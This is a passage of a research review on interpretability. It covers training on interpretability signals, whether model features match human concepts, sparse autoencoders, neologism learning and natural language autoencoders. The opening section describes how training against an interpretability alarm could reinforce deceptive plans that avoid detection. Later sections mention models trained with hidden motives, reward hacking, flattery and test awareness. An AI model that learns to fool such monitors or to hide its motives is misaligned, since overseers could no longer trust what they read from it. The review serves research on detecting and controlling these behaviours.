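Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about straightforward training of language models. He defends only a different design, which separates beliefs, the system's expectations about what will happen, from desires, which score plans as good or bad. The system learns its beliefs by predicting what happens and its desires from reward. An interpretability tool reads the beliefs and influences the reward, which changes only the desires. Training on this reward therefore cannot directly reshape the beliefs so that the tool misreads them.

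Byrnes believes the human brain works roughly like this. People can feel good because they believe a distant friend is happy, so the brain's reward seems to respond to something inside its learned picture of the world. A language model has no such division, because the same training changes everything in it. A commenter suggested letting an interpretability-based reward update only parameters that represent desires, but nobody knows whether a language model has such parameters.

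Byrnes noted in a February 2026 correction that even the separated design has a gap. Suppose the system can already form two plans to deceive, one that sets off the alarm and one that doesn't. Reward can't create the second plan directly, but if the system tries it by chance, the reward makes it more common. A plan that only partly avoids the alarm might also earn some reward, and training could improve it step by step. Goodfire's frozen copy leaves a similar gap. The model can change the activations that the probes read only by writing different text, but training would reinforce any misleading text that happened to score well.

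*Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes a compromise: train on interpretability only at the very end. No training to make the model more capable should follow, because it could bring the bad behaviour back in a form that is harder to detect. Developers would run their safety tests on the version from before the last step, trust the new version no more than the old one, and make both equally available. This leaves them a model to test that hasn't been trained on interpretability, but it also means that any apparent improvement from the final step can't make an unsafe model acceptable for release.

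## Do the features of more capable models still match human concepts?

Every ban described so far began with a concept people could name, such as a hospital tag, a person's gender or text about crime. If more capable models rely increasingly on features that match no human concept, such bans will cover less of what the models do. The mismatch between features and human concepts takes four forms, and each causes a different problem for a ban.

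People sometimes have a concept for a feature but have not noticed the feature in the model. This was true at first of the inverted colours in Mount Sinai's emergency X-rays. Once somebody notices such a feature, a mask or a set of labelled examples works as it does for other features.

Other concepts are learnable, meaning that people have no word for them but could pick them up from examples. Before such a concept can be banned, somebody has to understand it well enough to judge whether the model should use it. The ban may then have to refer to examples instead of words.

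A concept that people can name can also be scattered, meaning that no single feature in the model corresponds to it. Several features may share the concept, or one feature may combine it with others. Banning only some of the features that share a concept lets the model use the rest instead, and banning a feature that combines concepts removes useful information, as SHIFT's ablations did on Gemma.

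Finally, some concepts may be impossible for anyone to understand, however good the explanation. A developer could still ablate such a concept, because ablation requires only a direction in activation space. But the developer could tell whether it was a shortcut or a real insight only from its effects, such as its effect on accuracy at a new hospital. Whatever reveals race in a chest X-ray may be one of these concepts, although race itself has a name.

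*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) similarly distinguishes ideas that people can understand but were unlikely to think of from concepts that people cannot represent. Nobody has yet shown that a model contains a concept of the second kind. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) leaves open whether people can in principle understand the non-human concepts that networks learn.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

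The best evidence that people can learn new concepts from a model comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess only by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal representations for knowledge that human players lack (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023).

They began by comparing the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with its activations for the same number of positions from human games. In each set, they counted the independent directions the activations covered, as a rough measure of how many concepts the games involve. In the last layer before the network splits into separate parts for choosing moves and judging positions, the activations covered 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games. The positions themselves were about equally varied, covering 728 directions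 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games.

AlphaZero's games produce about 5% more structure at this layer. Schut and colleagues accept that this only hints at new concepts. The network learned from its own games, so it may simply represent such positions in more detail.

To find individual concepts, they used the search that AlphaZero performs before it moves. The search explores many continuations and settles on one. If AlphaZero prefers that continuation because of some concept, the concept should be more strongly present there than in the continuations it rejected. The method therefore looks for a direction v that satisfies

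v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations t moves into the preferred continuation and z⁻ₜ is the list at the same point in a rejected one. Among the directions that satisfy this, it picks the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. (As written, a direction made up entirely of zeros would qualify, so an implementation also needs a rule to exclude it.) For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

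The method worked well on concepts that already have names. Directions for individual pieces satisfied the inequality in 99% of new cases, and directions for strategic themes did so in 92%. Adding a theme's direction to the activations also made AlphaZero better at puzzles on that theme, so the network uses these directions.

Most of the unnamed directions were of no use for teaching, because they stood for familiar ideas or applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues filtered them in three ways:

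1. They searched only in positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late in training.
2. They tested whether each concept was teachable. The student was an earlier version of the network that chose AlphaZero's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of these positions and had to improve on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
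3. They tested whether each concept was new, by trying to rebuild its direction from the main directions in human games and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of the original directions survived. Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each player solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

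| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for three of the players and 16 for the other. Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterwards. An improvement this large would be fairly unlikely by chance if the two sets were equally hard, but Schut and colleagues say the difficulty may have varied. There was also no comparison group that studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may come from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

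One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop only to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where a human player would have put it in the first place. The pawn move leaves a weakness that makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept involved gaining space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one puzzle before studying this concept but missed the move in a later puzzle.

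The ideas were strange but not entirely new to chess players, who already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero differs from human players mainly in when it applies such ideas. Humans learn rules of thumb, such as getting the king to safety early, which may keep them from considering some plans.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that superhuman systems have learnable concepts, but it was unlikely to find ungraspable ones, because the teachability test would tend to remove them. The 97.6% that failed is not an estimate of how many concepts are ungraspable either, since a direction could fail for more ordinary reasons. Chess is also unusually favourable for teaching. The students were world-class experts, and a strong engine can check any idea within minutes. A doctor who wanted to know whether an unfamiliar feature of an X-ray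 was a shortcut would have neither advantage.

### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

Much of the evidence for a gap between language models' features and human concepts comes from what sparse autoencoders fail to capture, but part of that evidence reflects a fault in the measurement. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on ten language models and found that the usual score hides most of the error.

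The score is the share of the variance in the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. In many models, a few activations take on enormous values that have little to do with the content of the text. As a result, a single direction can carry nearly all the variance. An autoencoder reproduces that direction almost perfectly, so

share unexplained elsewhere ≈ total share unexplained / (1 − w)

where w is the dominant direction's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 99.9%, which leaves only 0.11% for everything else. The autoencoder explained 99.96% of the total variance. The missing 0.04% sounds trivial, but it amounts to 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, the figure was between 12% and 33%.

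The dominant direction also distorts which features are chosen for people to review. Suppose it is (1, 0). One autoencoder might learn a single entry for that direction, while another might learn the entries (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) and use each at a strength of 0.625, which also gives (1, 0). A common type of autoencoder limits only the number of active entries, not their strength, so its training does not favor the single entry. But setting one of the pair to zero leaves (0.5, −0.375) or (0.5, 0.375), which has a sideways component unrelated to any concept. This raises the loss, which makes the entry look important.

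This seems to happen in practice. When Delisle and Tan retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2 from a different random start, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. SHIFT uses the same kind of importance to select features for human review. On an affected model, a reviewer could therefore spend most of the time judging features that arose by chance in one training run.

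Delisle and Tan reduce the instability by removing the dominant direction, training the autoencoder on what is left, and adding the direction back afterwards. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Instability in the top features therefore comes mostly from the autoencoder.

Other problems remained after the correction. The unexplained share outside the dominant direction fell by about a third in Qwen, to roughly 22%, but by less than 5% in the other models tested. Across the whole dictionary, between 44% and 68% of features recurred. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work finding that the spaces spanned by groups of features recur much more reliably than individual features. Banning a group may therefore be less arbitrary than banning a single feature.

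It is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from the models themselves. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists two possible sources. An autoencoder may be badly fitted, or the activations may have structure that no short sum of directions can describe, such as a component spread over many dimensions. The second would be a property of the model, but it remains a proposed explanation.

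The survey also warns against comparing published figures for this "dark matter", because they measure different things. For Claude 3 Sonnet, autoencoders explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Neither percentage measures how much of Claude's computation people understand.

Comparing small and large versions of the same model gives a hint about the trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) reports the leftover error for seven such pairs, using 8,192 dictionary entries for each model. With 64 entries active at a time, the larger version had the larger error in six of the seven pairs. Most of the differences were small, such as 0.242 against 0.234 for two sizes of Gemma 3. The largest was 0.285 against 0.241, for the text model F2LLM. The result fits a growing gap, but a dictionary of fixed size would produce the same pattern, because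 larger models usually have more activations per layer to describe.

### Missing, split and merged features

An autoencoder can miss ordinary concepts that rarely appear in text. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024), in *Decoding Dark Matter*, describe a dictionary for Claude that has entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for smaller places such as coffee shops or street intersections. If a concept appears only once in a billion words, capturing it reliably may take a dictionary with a billion entries.

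Muhamed and colleagues reduced this problem by training an existing autoencoder further on text from one field, such as physics. The specialised dictionary covered more of the field's rare words than one trained further on general text. Using specialised dictionaries in the biography test raised accuracy on the worst group by 12.5%. The language model was the same in both cases, so it already had the concepts that the general dictionary missed. People would recognise these concepts, but would not notice them when using the general dictionary to choose what to ban.

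Dictionary size also matters, because entries tend to split in larger dictionaries. A small dictionary might have one entry for a city, and a large one might have separate entries for its districts. *FADE* (2025) suggests that this makes features harder to describe. A slightly inaccurate description can still match the broad entry but miss the narrow one. Features can therefore seem less understandable in a larger dictionary even though the model hasn't changed.

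An autoencoder can also merge two properties that usually occur together into one entry, because it has to use few entries at a time. In biographies where most nurses are women, for example, a single entry might stand for "female nurse". Someone who ablates that entry to remove gender also removes evidence about the profession.

Models may themselves merge concepts that humans keep separate. Schut and colleagues found that directions for individual chess pieces worked slightly less well in the part of AlphaZero that estimates who is winning. They suspect that this part represents bishops and knights as one group because they are worth about the same. A better autoencoder would not separate concepts that the model represents as one.

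### Features that resist description

Many dictionary entries have no obvious meaning. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), Liu and Deng counted the features that are clearly tied to a group of related words. They used the model's weights to find the ten words that each feature makes most likely. A feature passed if these words looked alike, the model represented them similarly, and the feature's effect was concentrated on a few words. One feature that passed promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

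On average, 24% of features passed in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from almost nothing in the early layers to over 50% in the last. In at least 88% of the pairs tested in every layer, removing the feature that passed changed the score of its main word by more than removing a comparable feature that failed.

Some of the three quarters of features that failed the test may still be understandable to humans. A feature for sarcasm or bad financial advice might fail because no short list of words captures it. Other features may do internal work, such as controlling which earlier words the model attends to, and a description of the texts that activate them would miss this. Someone could perhaps understand such a feature as a step in a computation, but it would be hard to judge whether it is a shortcut, because the same step might serve good and bad purposes.

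The nearly equal figures for the two Gemma models are also weak evidence about the effect of size, because Liu and Deng set each model's pass marks at the median of one of its own layers. If all the larger model's features were less closely tied to words, its pass marks would have been lower too.

### Are different models learning the same concepts?

The main argument against a widening gap is that good models of the same world should come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from images and others from text. If people's concepts also reflect that reality, models might become easier to understand as they become more capable.

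The original evidence came from 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, the researchers used an image model to find the ten most similar pictures and a language model to find the ten captions most similar to its own. They then counted how many of those captions belonged to those pictures. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke, Zverev and colleagues repeated the test with far more pictures. An average of 1.35 of the ten neighbours matched with 1,024 pictures, but only 0.08 matched with 15 million. In a small collection, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be any other car, so the models easily agree. In a large one, the closest match might be a car photographed from the same angle for the image model, but a caption about the same make for the language model. Two image models still agreed with each other in the larger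 collections. The improvement with better language models also levelled off among recent ones.

Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language models share broad categories but not fine distinctions. Many shortcuts rely on fine distinctions, such as the differences in equipment and image processing that reveal which hospital an image came from.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger models can look more alike for purely statistical reasons. Many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and this baseline rises with the number of activations per layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which raises the scores of models with more layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by measuring how similar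 the models seemed when each picture was paired with a random caption. After the correction, larger models largely stopped looking more alike on scores that compare the overall arrangement of representations. Models still agreed on which items are close neighbours, but not on how close they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that these scores differ in more than scale, because some compare distances and others compare only which items are related. It proposes that the relations converge, both locally and across the whole collection. The evidence for global convergence comes from spanning trees that link all the items with the shortest possible total distance.

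Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies seem to conflict because they test for stronger or weaker forms of agreement. About 88% of the tree links that an image model and a language model shared only joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees add little to the evidence from nearest neighbours. Agreement fell in Koepke and colleagues' test partly because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer among 15 million items than among 1,024. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the collection, agreement stays roughly stable.

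Shi and colleagues also found that correcting the best match across layers can itself remove a trend. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation between model size and similarity from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, the corrected similarity kept its original trend. It is therefore still unclear whether models converge overall, although broad local similarity is well established.

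Even if all models learned the same features, that would not make the features match human concepts. Models trained on similar data could all learn a useful feature that nobody recognises.

### Comparisons with the brain

Comparisons with human brains are more relevant, and they also show early gains that level off. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) used the activations of over 600 vision models to predict recordings from the brains of people and macaques looking at pictures. Models trained with more data and computing power gave better predictions in all eight datasets, but the improvement flattened out. Further training on brain recordings usually improved the predictions further.

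Language models follow a similar pattern. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) finds that better-performing models match brain activity more closely, with diminishing returns. In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026), models with about 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion. Even the early gains may be partly an artefact of model size. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes a study in which the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed when trained models were compared with untrained ones of the same dimensions.

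These tests also measure only whether a weighted sum of a model's activations can predict the brain's response, not whether the brain's response can predict the activations. A model with every human concept and a thousand alien ones would score as well as a model with only the human concepts. The plateau therefore doesn't show that models have begun to move away from human concepts, nor does the earlier rise show that they lacked alien ones.

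### Has anyone measured it directly?

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) is the closest thing to a direct test for vision models. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues asked people to interpret features from six models of the same general design. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from pictures with category labels. The other four were foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 had learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with text.

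The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on each model and picked the features that mattered most for classifying the same 559 pictures. For each feature, participants saw nine pictures that activated it strongly, with heat maps of where it was active. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new picture. Others described the feature in a few words. The analysis covers about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

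| Model | Click score (50 is chance) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models were harder to interpret than ViT-B, which is about the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, even though they scored lowest on clicks and agreement. A reviewer might therefore confidently ban a feature for the wrong reason.

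Colin and colleagues found no statistically significant correlation between interpretability and performance, and concluded that interpretability and capability are unrelated. With six models, however, a correlation has to be stronger than about ±0.8 to be significant. All six correlations with classification and segmentation (dividing a picture into its parts) were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77. These results fit a decline in interpretability as capability grows at least as well as they fit no relationship. Correlations with a third task, telling which parts of a picture belong to the same object, were close to zero.

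Two comparisons in the table suggest that greater capability does not necessarily make features harder to understand. ViT-B is larger than ViT-S but scored higher on clicks and agreement. DINOv3 is one of the most capable of the six models and did much better than DINOv2 on clicks. DINOv3's training encourages features that respond to small areas of a picture, which people generally found easier to interpret, so the training method may matter more than capability.

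The study also exposed a flaw in earlier tests. Those tests showed people pictures that activated a feature strongly and others that activated it weakly, then asked which of two new pictures would activate it. Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating pictures with uninformative ones. People should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, because they could still rule out the wrong picture. Subtracting these baselines reversed the ranking of the two models.

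Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable language models, has found evidence that training can narrow the gap between models' features and human concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes models that learn to make predictions through more than 33,000 named concepts, plus an unnamed channel for whatever those concepts don't cover. As training compute grew about a thousandfold, the models predicted the named concepts more accurately and relied on them for more of each prediction. The eight-billion-parameter model scored within about 10% of similar-sized models that had used two to 16 times as much compute. These results apply only to models built this way, and the unnamed channel could still carry a shortcut.

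Nobody seems to have measured how well people can name the features of increasingly capable ordinary language models. The closest studies use language models to write the descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) finds that larger models generally describe features more accurately, but it tested each model with a different autoencoder. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) trained models with seven to 72 billion parameters to name the topic represented by a set of activations, though every topic already had a name. Larger models did better, and their performance improved faster with size than their knowledge of the topics did. Automated scores are also unreliable, since *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) finds that most of their variation comes from choices in the scoring procedure.

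A proper measurement would need a family of models that differ in capability but were trained on the same data. Researchers would need to train several autoencoders on each model, with the dominant direction removed and dictionaries of different sizes, to separate changes in the model from changes in the autoencoder. They would have to choose features by their influence on the same set of answers and report how much of that influence the dictionary misses. Otherwise, a model could score well because participants never saw its strangest features. Researchers should also test groups of features, because a concept spread across several features may make sense only when they are viewed together.

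Participants would then have to predict when a feature is active in new examples, a test that *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) recommends for unfamiliar machine concepts. Correct predictions are harder to fake than a plausible description, and the test works for concepts without names. Finally, participants would need to take the test before and after being taught, as the grandmasters did, and be compared with a control group that studied unrelated examples. Features that people could predict only after teaching would be learnable. If they still couldn't predict a feature, it might represent a concept people can't grasp, or they might need a better teacher.

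## Can a feature be forbidden when no human word fits it?

A feature can be forbidden without being named, as long as there is another way to pick it out. A mask does this with pixels, and an ablation does it with a direction in activation space. Deciding that the model shouldn't use the feature is harder. The name "hospital tag" is almost enough to decide this, but for a feature without a name, somebody has to find other evidence.

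### Sorting examples into two groups

People can define a feature without naming it if they can sort examples into two groups. They run the model on both groups and look for a direction in activation space, often called a concept activation vector, that separates them. For example, a radiologist might pick out X-rays that look odd in some hard-to-describe way, or a developer might compare the X-rays that a network gets wrong at a new hospital with those it gets right. Schut and colleagues found AlphaZero's unnamed chess concepts in a similar way.

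Whoever sorts the examples decides what counts as bad, whether that is the radiologist relying on a trained eye or the developer relying on a list of wrong answers. But the resulting direction can include much more than the feature they have in mind.

A model with two activations shows how. Suppose that

h = (c + n, n)

where c is 1 if the unwanted feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and n is an unrelated signal that varies from example to example. A linear classifier can detect the feature perfectly by subtracting the second activation from the first, which gives it the weights (1, −1). But the feature itself changes only the first activation, so its direction is (1, 0). Projecting out the classifier's direction leaves (n + c/2, n + c/2), which still contains half of the feature in each activation. Projecting out (1, 0) leaves (0, n), and the feature is gone.

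*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) identifies this weakness and proposes a pattern-based direction as a remedy. The method predicts the activations from the group instead of the group from the activations. With two groups, this gives the difference between their average activations, which is (1, 0) in the example as long as n has the same average in both. The new directions also worked better for correcting shortcuts in image models.

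The remedy fails if something else differs between the groups. If n is higher by 0.5 on average when the feature is present, the difference between the averages is (1.5, 0.5). Ablating that direction weakens n and still leaves a trace of c. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) points out that both methods fit each concept's direction independently, so nothing keeps correlated concepts separate.

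When a feature has a name, people can often guess what correlates with it and balance the groups. If nobody can say what the feature is, they can't tell which differences between the groups belong to it. Matched pairs help a little. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) used pairs of answers to the same request, one with an unwanted trait and one without, so that the topic could not become part of the definition. Anything that always accompanies the trait still becomes part of the definition.

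### Inventing a word

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should invent words for concepts that only machines have. Their premise is that people and machines divide up the world differently. For example, AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised top players and may have been based on a general idea that no human had.

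Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim have two main reasons for wanting a new word rather than just a long description. First, words combine, so someone who has a word for a machine's idea of a good answer can ask for an answer that is good in that sense and also short. Second, a familiar word can mislead. Researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a word only lets people refer to a concept, and that understanding it is a separate step.

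Their method, neologism learning, adds one new token to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that token's embedding, so the model behaves as before whenever the token is absent. The training prompts use the token in an ordinary sentence, such as "Give me a ___ answer", and training adjusts the embedding until the model gives the intended kind of answer.

One of their new words stood for what the language model Gemma rates as a good answer. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them, then trained the word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for "extremely" good answers in this sense, Gemma wrote answers that it later scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The word "not" had never appeared with the new word in training. So people can ask for the opposite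 of a concept they can't define, although the 0.6-point difference is modest.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma. They trained a word for each of seven simple concepts on 2,100 examples. They also asked Gemma what each word meant, then tested the description by putting it into a prompt in place of the word, which they call plug-in evaluation. The table shows how far each prompt moved Gemma from its normal behaviour (0%) towards that of the training examples (100%).

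| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote the long descriptions from Gemma's replies to 12 questions about the word. Those replies could also display the behaviour, so the descriptions may be based partly on that behaviour rather than on Gemma's own account of the word.

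A harder concept was "more probable under a stronger model". An answer counted if Gemini gave it a higher average probability than it gave a reference answer. Gemini's probabilities identify these answers, so nobody needs to know what they have in common. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

But Gemma seems to have partly learned a simpler meaning for the word, which is that answers should be short. When the researchers asked only for probable answers, 63% of the answers were also short. When they asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, and success on probability fell to 24%. Hewitt and colleagues read the 4% as evidence that Gemma doesn't just shorten its answers to make them more probable. But the fall to 24% suggests that much of the earlier success came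 from keeping answers short.

### Synonyms that only work on machines

Some of Gemma's descriptions made no sense to people but still worked. When asked for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, Gemma's response defined the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without" and included "lack" among the synonyms. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same word reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Similarly, asking for an "unrivaled" answer produced flattery, and asking for a "tiny" one made wrong answers more common.

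Part of this may come from how training began, with each new embedding copied from that of an ordinary word. The new word for short answers started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The new word for flattery and the one for frequent use of "like" both started from "single", and their synonyms included "unique" and "solitary". The synonyms may therefore reflect the starting word as much as the concept.

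Machine-only synonyms give reviewers reason not to rely on how a feature's description reads. A reviewer who saw "tiny" next to a feature would be unlikely to suspect that the feature encouraged wrong answers. The description may not even use existing words. Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, found that when they asked a model about a new word, it sometimes made up others. Plug-in evaluation can show that a description has the right effect without ruling out other effects of the word.

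### Using a new word as a ban

The simplest ban is to ask for answers that are "not" the new word. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with five concepts. When the words had appeared in only one kind of prompt during training, asking for "not" the concept still moved Gemma 24% of the way towards it, on average. Training on more varied prompts, some with "not", and limiting the size of the embedding reduced this to 9%. A prompt that doesn't mention the word scores 0% by definition, so on this measure, forbidding the concept by name made it slightly more common than not mentioning the word.

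A new word can also limit an unwanted trait that a model picks up in training. Africa and Holmes build on inoculation prompting, which pairs every harmful training example with an instruction that asks for the harm, such as "You give dangerous extreme sports advice." The model learns to link the trait to the instruction and shows it much less otherwise. But anyone can bring the trait back by typing an English instruction. Africa and Holmes therefore train a new token on about a thousand matched pairs of answers, use it as the entire instruction during fine-tuning, and delete it before release.

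They compared the new token with the best English instruction on reckless sports advice. When a fine-tuned Qwen model was given the English instruction, 32% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.1% when it was given the token. The token also helped against reward hacking. On harassment it did worse than English, with Qwen scoring 50 out of 100 with the token and 25 with English. It also failed on sycophancy.

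The token hides the trait without deleting it. An automated search for trigger prompts, with full access to the model's weights, brought the trait back almost as strongly in Gemma as with the English version. The search was about half as effective in another model, OLMo, and failed on Qwen.

A new word has no advantage in itself if an English one will do. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) defined a "quarantine" token through 300 million tokens of documents about AI systems that misbehave only when the quarantine token is present. After training on risky advice with this token present, a model gave risky advice in 21% of its answers without the token, compared with 49% for a model that had not read the documents. Inoculation in ordinary English reduced risky advice further. Prompts that resembled the quarantine setting brought misbehaviour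 back, even without the token.

All the traits in these tests had English names. Africa and Holmes's method would not need a name, since the pairs define the token, but someone would still have to say which answer in each pair is bad.

### Descriptions written by a model

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is an attempt to have a model write the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced it at Anthropic. It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. One, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few short passages of English. The other, the reconstructor, turns the English back into an activation. Training pushes the reconstruction towards the original:

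loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

Here h is the activation, V(h) is the description and R(V(h)) is the reconstruction. No person labels the activations. The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be in readable English, so both copies first learn from summaries written by Claude, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser close to that style. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in the activations of three Claude models.

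The descriptions can also supply a direction to ablate. When Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme, the description of its activations mentioned "rabbit". The researchers changed this to "mouse" and changed the other rhyme words to match. They then reconstructed activations from both versions of the description and took the difference. Adding that difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

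Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions in several other ways:

- They tested whether a reader could recover facts that the activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. This improved with training.
- They measured how often the descriptions mentioned that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. Mentions became more frequent when they strengthened the model's internal signal for being tested, and usually less frequent when they made the test more realistic.
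- They gave NLAs to an AI agent investigating a model with a hidden, deliberately trained motive. The agent could find the motive without access to the training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found many invented details in the descriptions. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names or quotations. Statements that recurred at neighbouring words were also more often right. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes.

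*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text either contradicted or did not support 76–93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. This test may be too strict, since the text would also not support a correct claim about what the model plans to write next. Yet a reader with only the descriptions could classify the texts correctly 79–86% of the time. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims.

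Reconstruction rewards a description for identifying an activation, even if the description is false. In one of Lek and colleagues' examples, the text reveals a singer's real name, but the description gives several wrong names. Those names still indicate that a real name is coming, which may be most of the information needed to reconstruct the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026) make this their main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They add that steering experiments show that a described state affects behaviour, but not that "belief" or any other word in the description is the right word for that state.

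Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, made the descriptions substantially more accurate by having an AI judge reward true claims and penalise false ones in the last 50 steps of training. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague. The judge could only check claims against the text, so this method does little to improve claims about the model's reasoning, which matter most for banning a feature.

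A ban requires knowing whether an answer depends on a feature, and NLAs seem poor at revealing this. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) showed an AI agent a conversation and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked whether the change would alter the model's behaviour. The agent did no better with an NLA, a sparse autoencoder or a model trained to answer questions about activations than with the conversation alone. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behaviour. NLAs did better at finding the hidden motive, perhaps because developers had deliberately trained that motive into the model.

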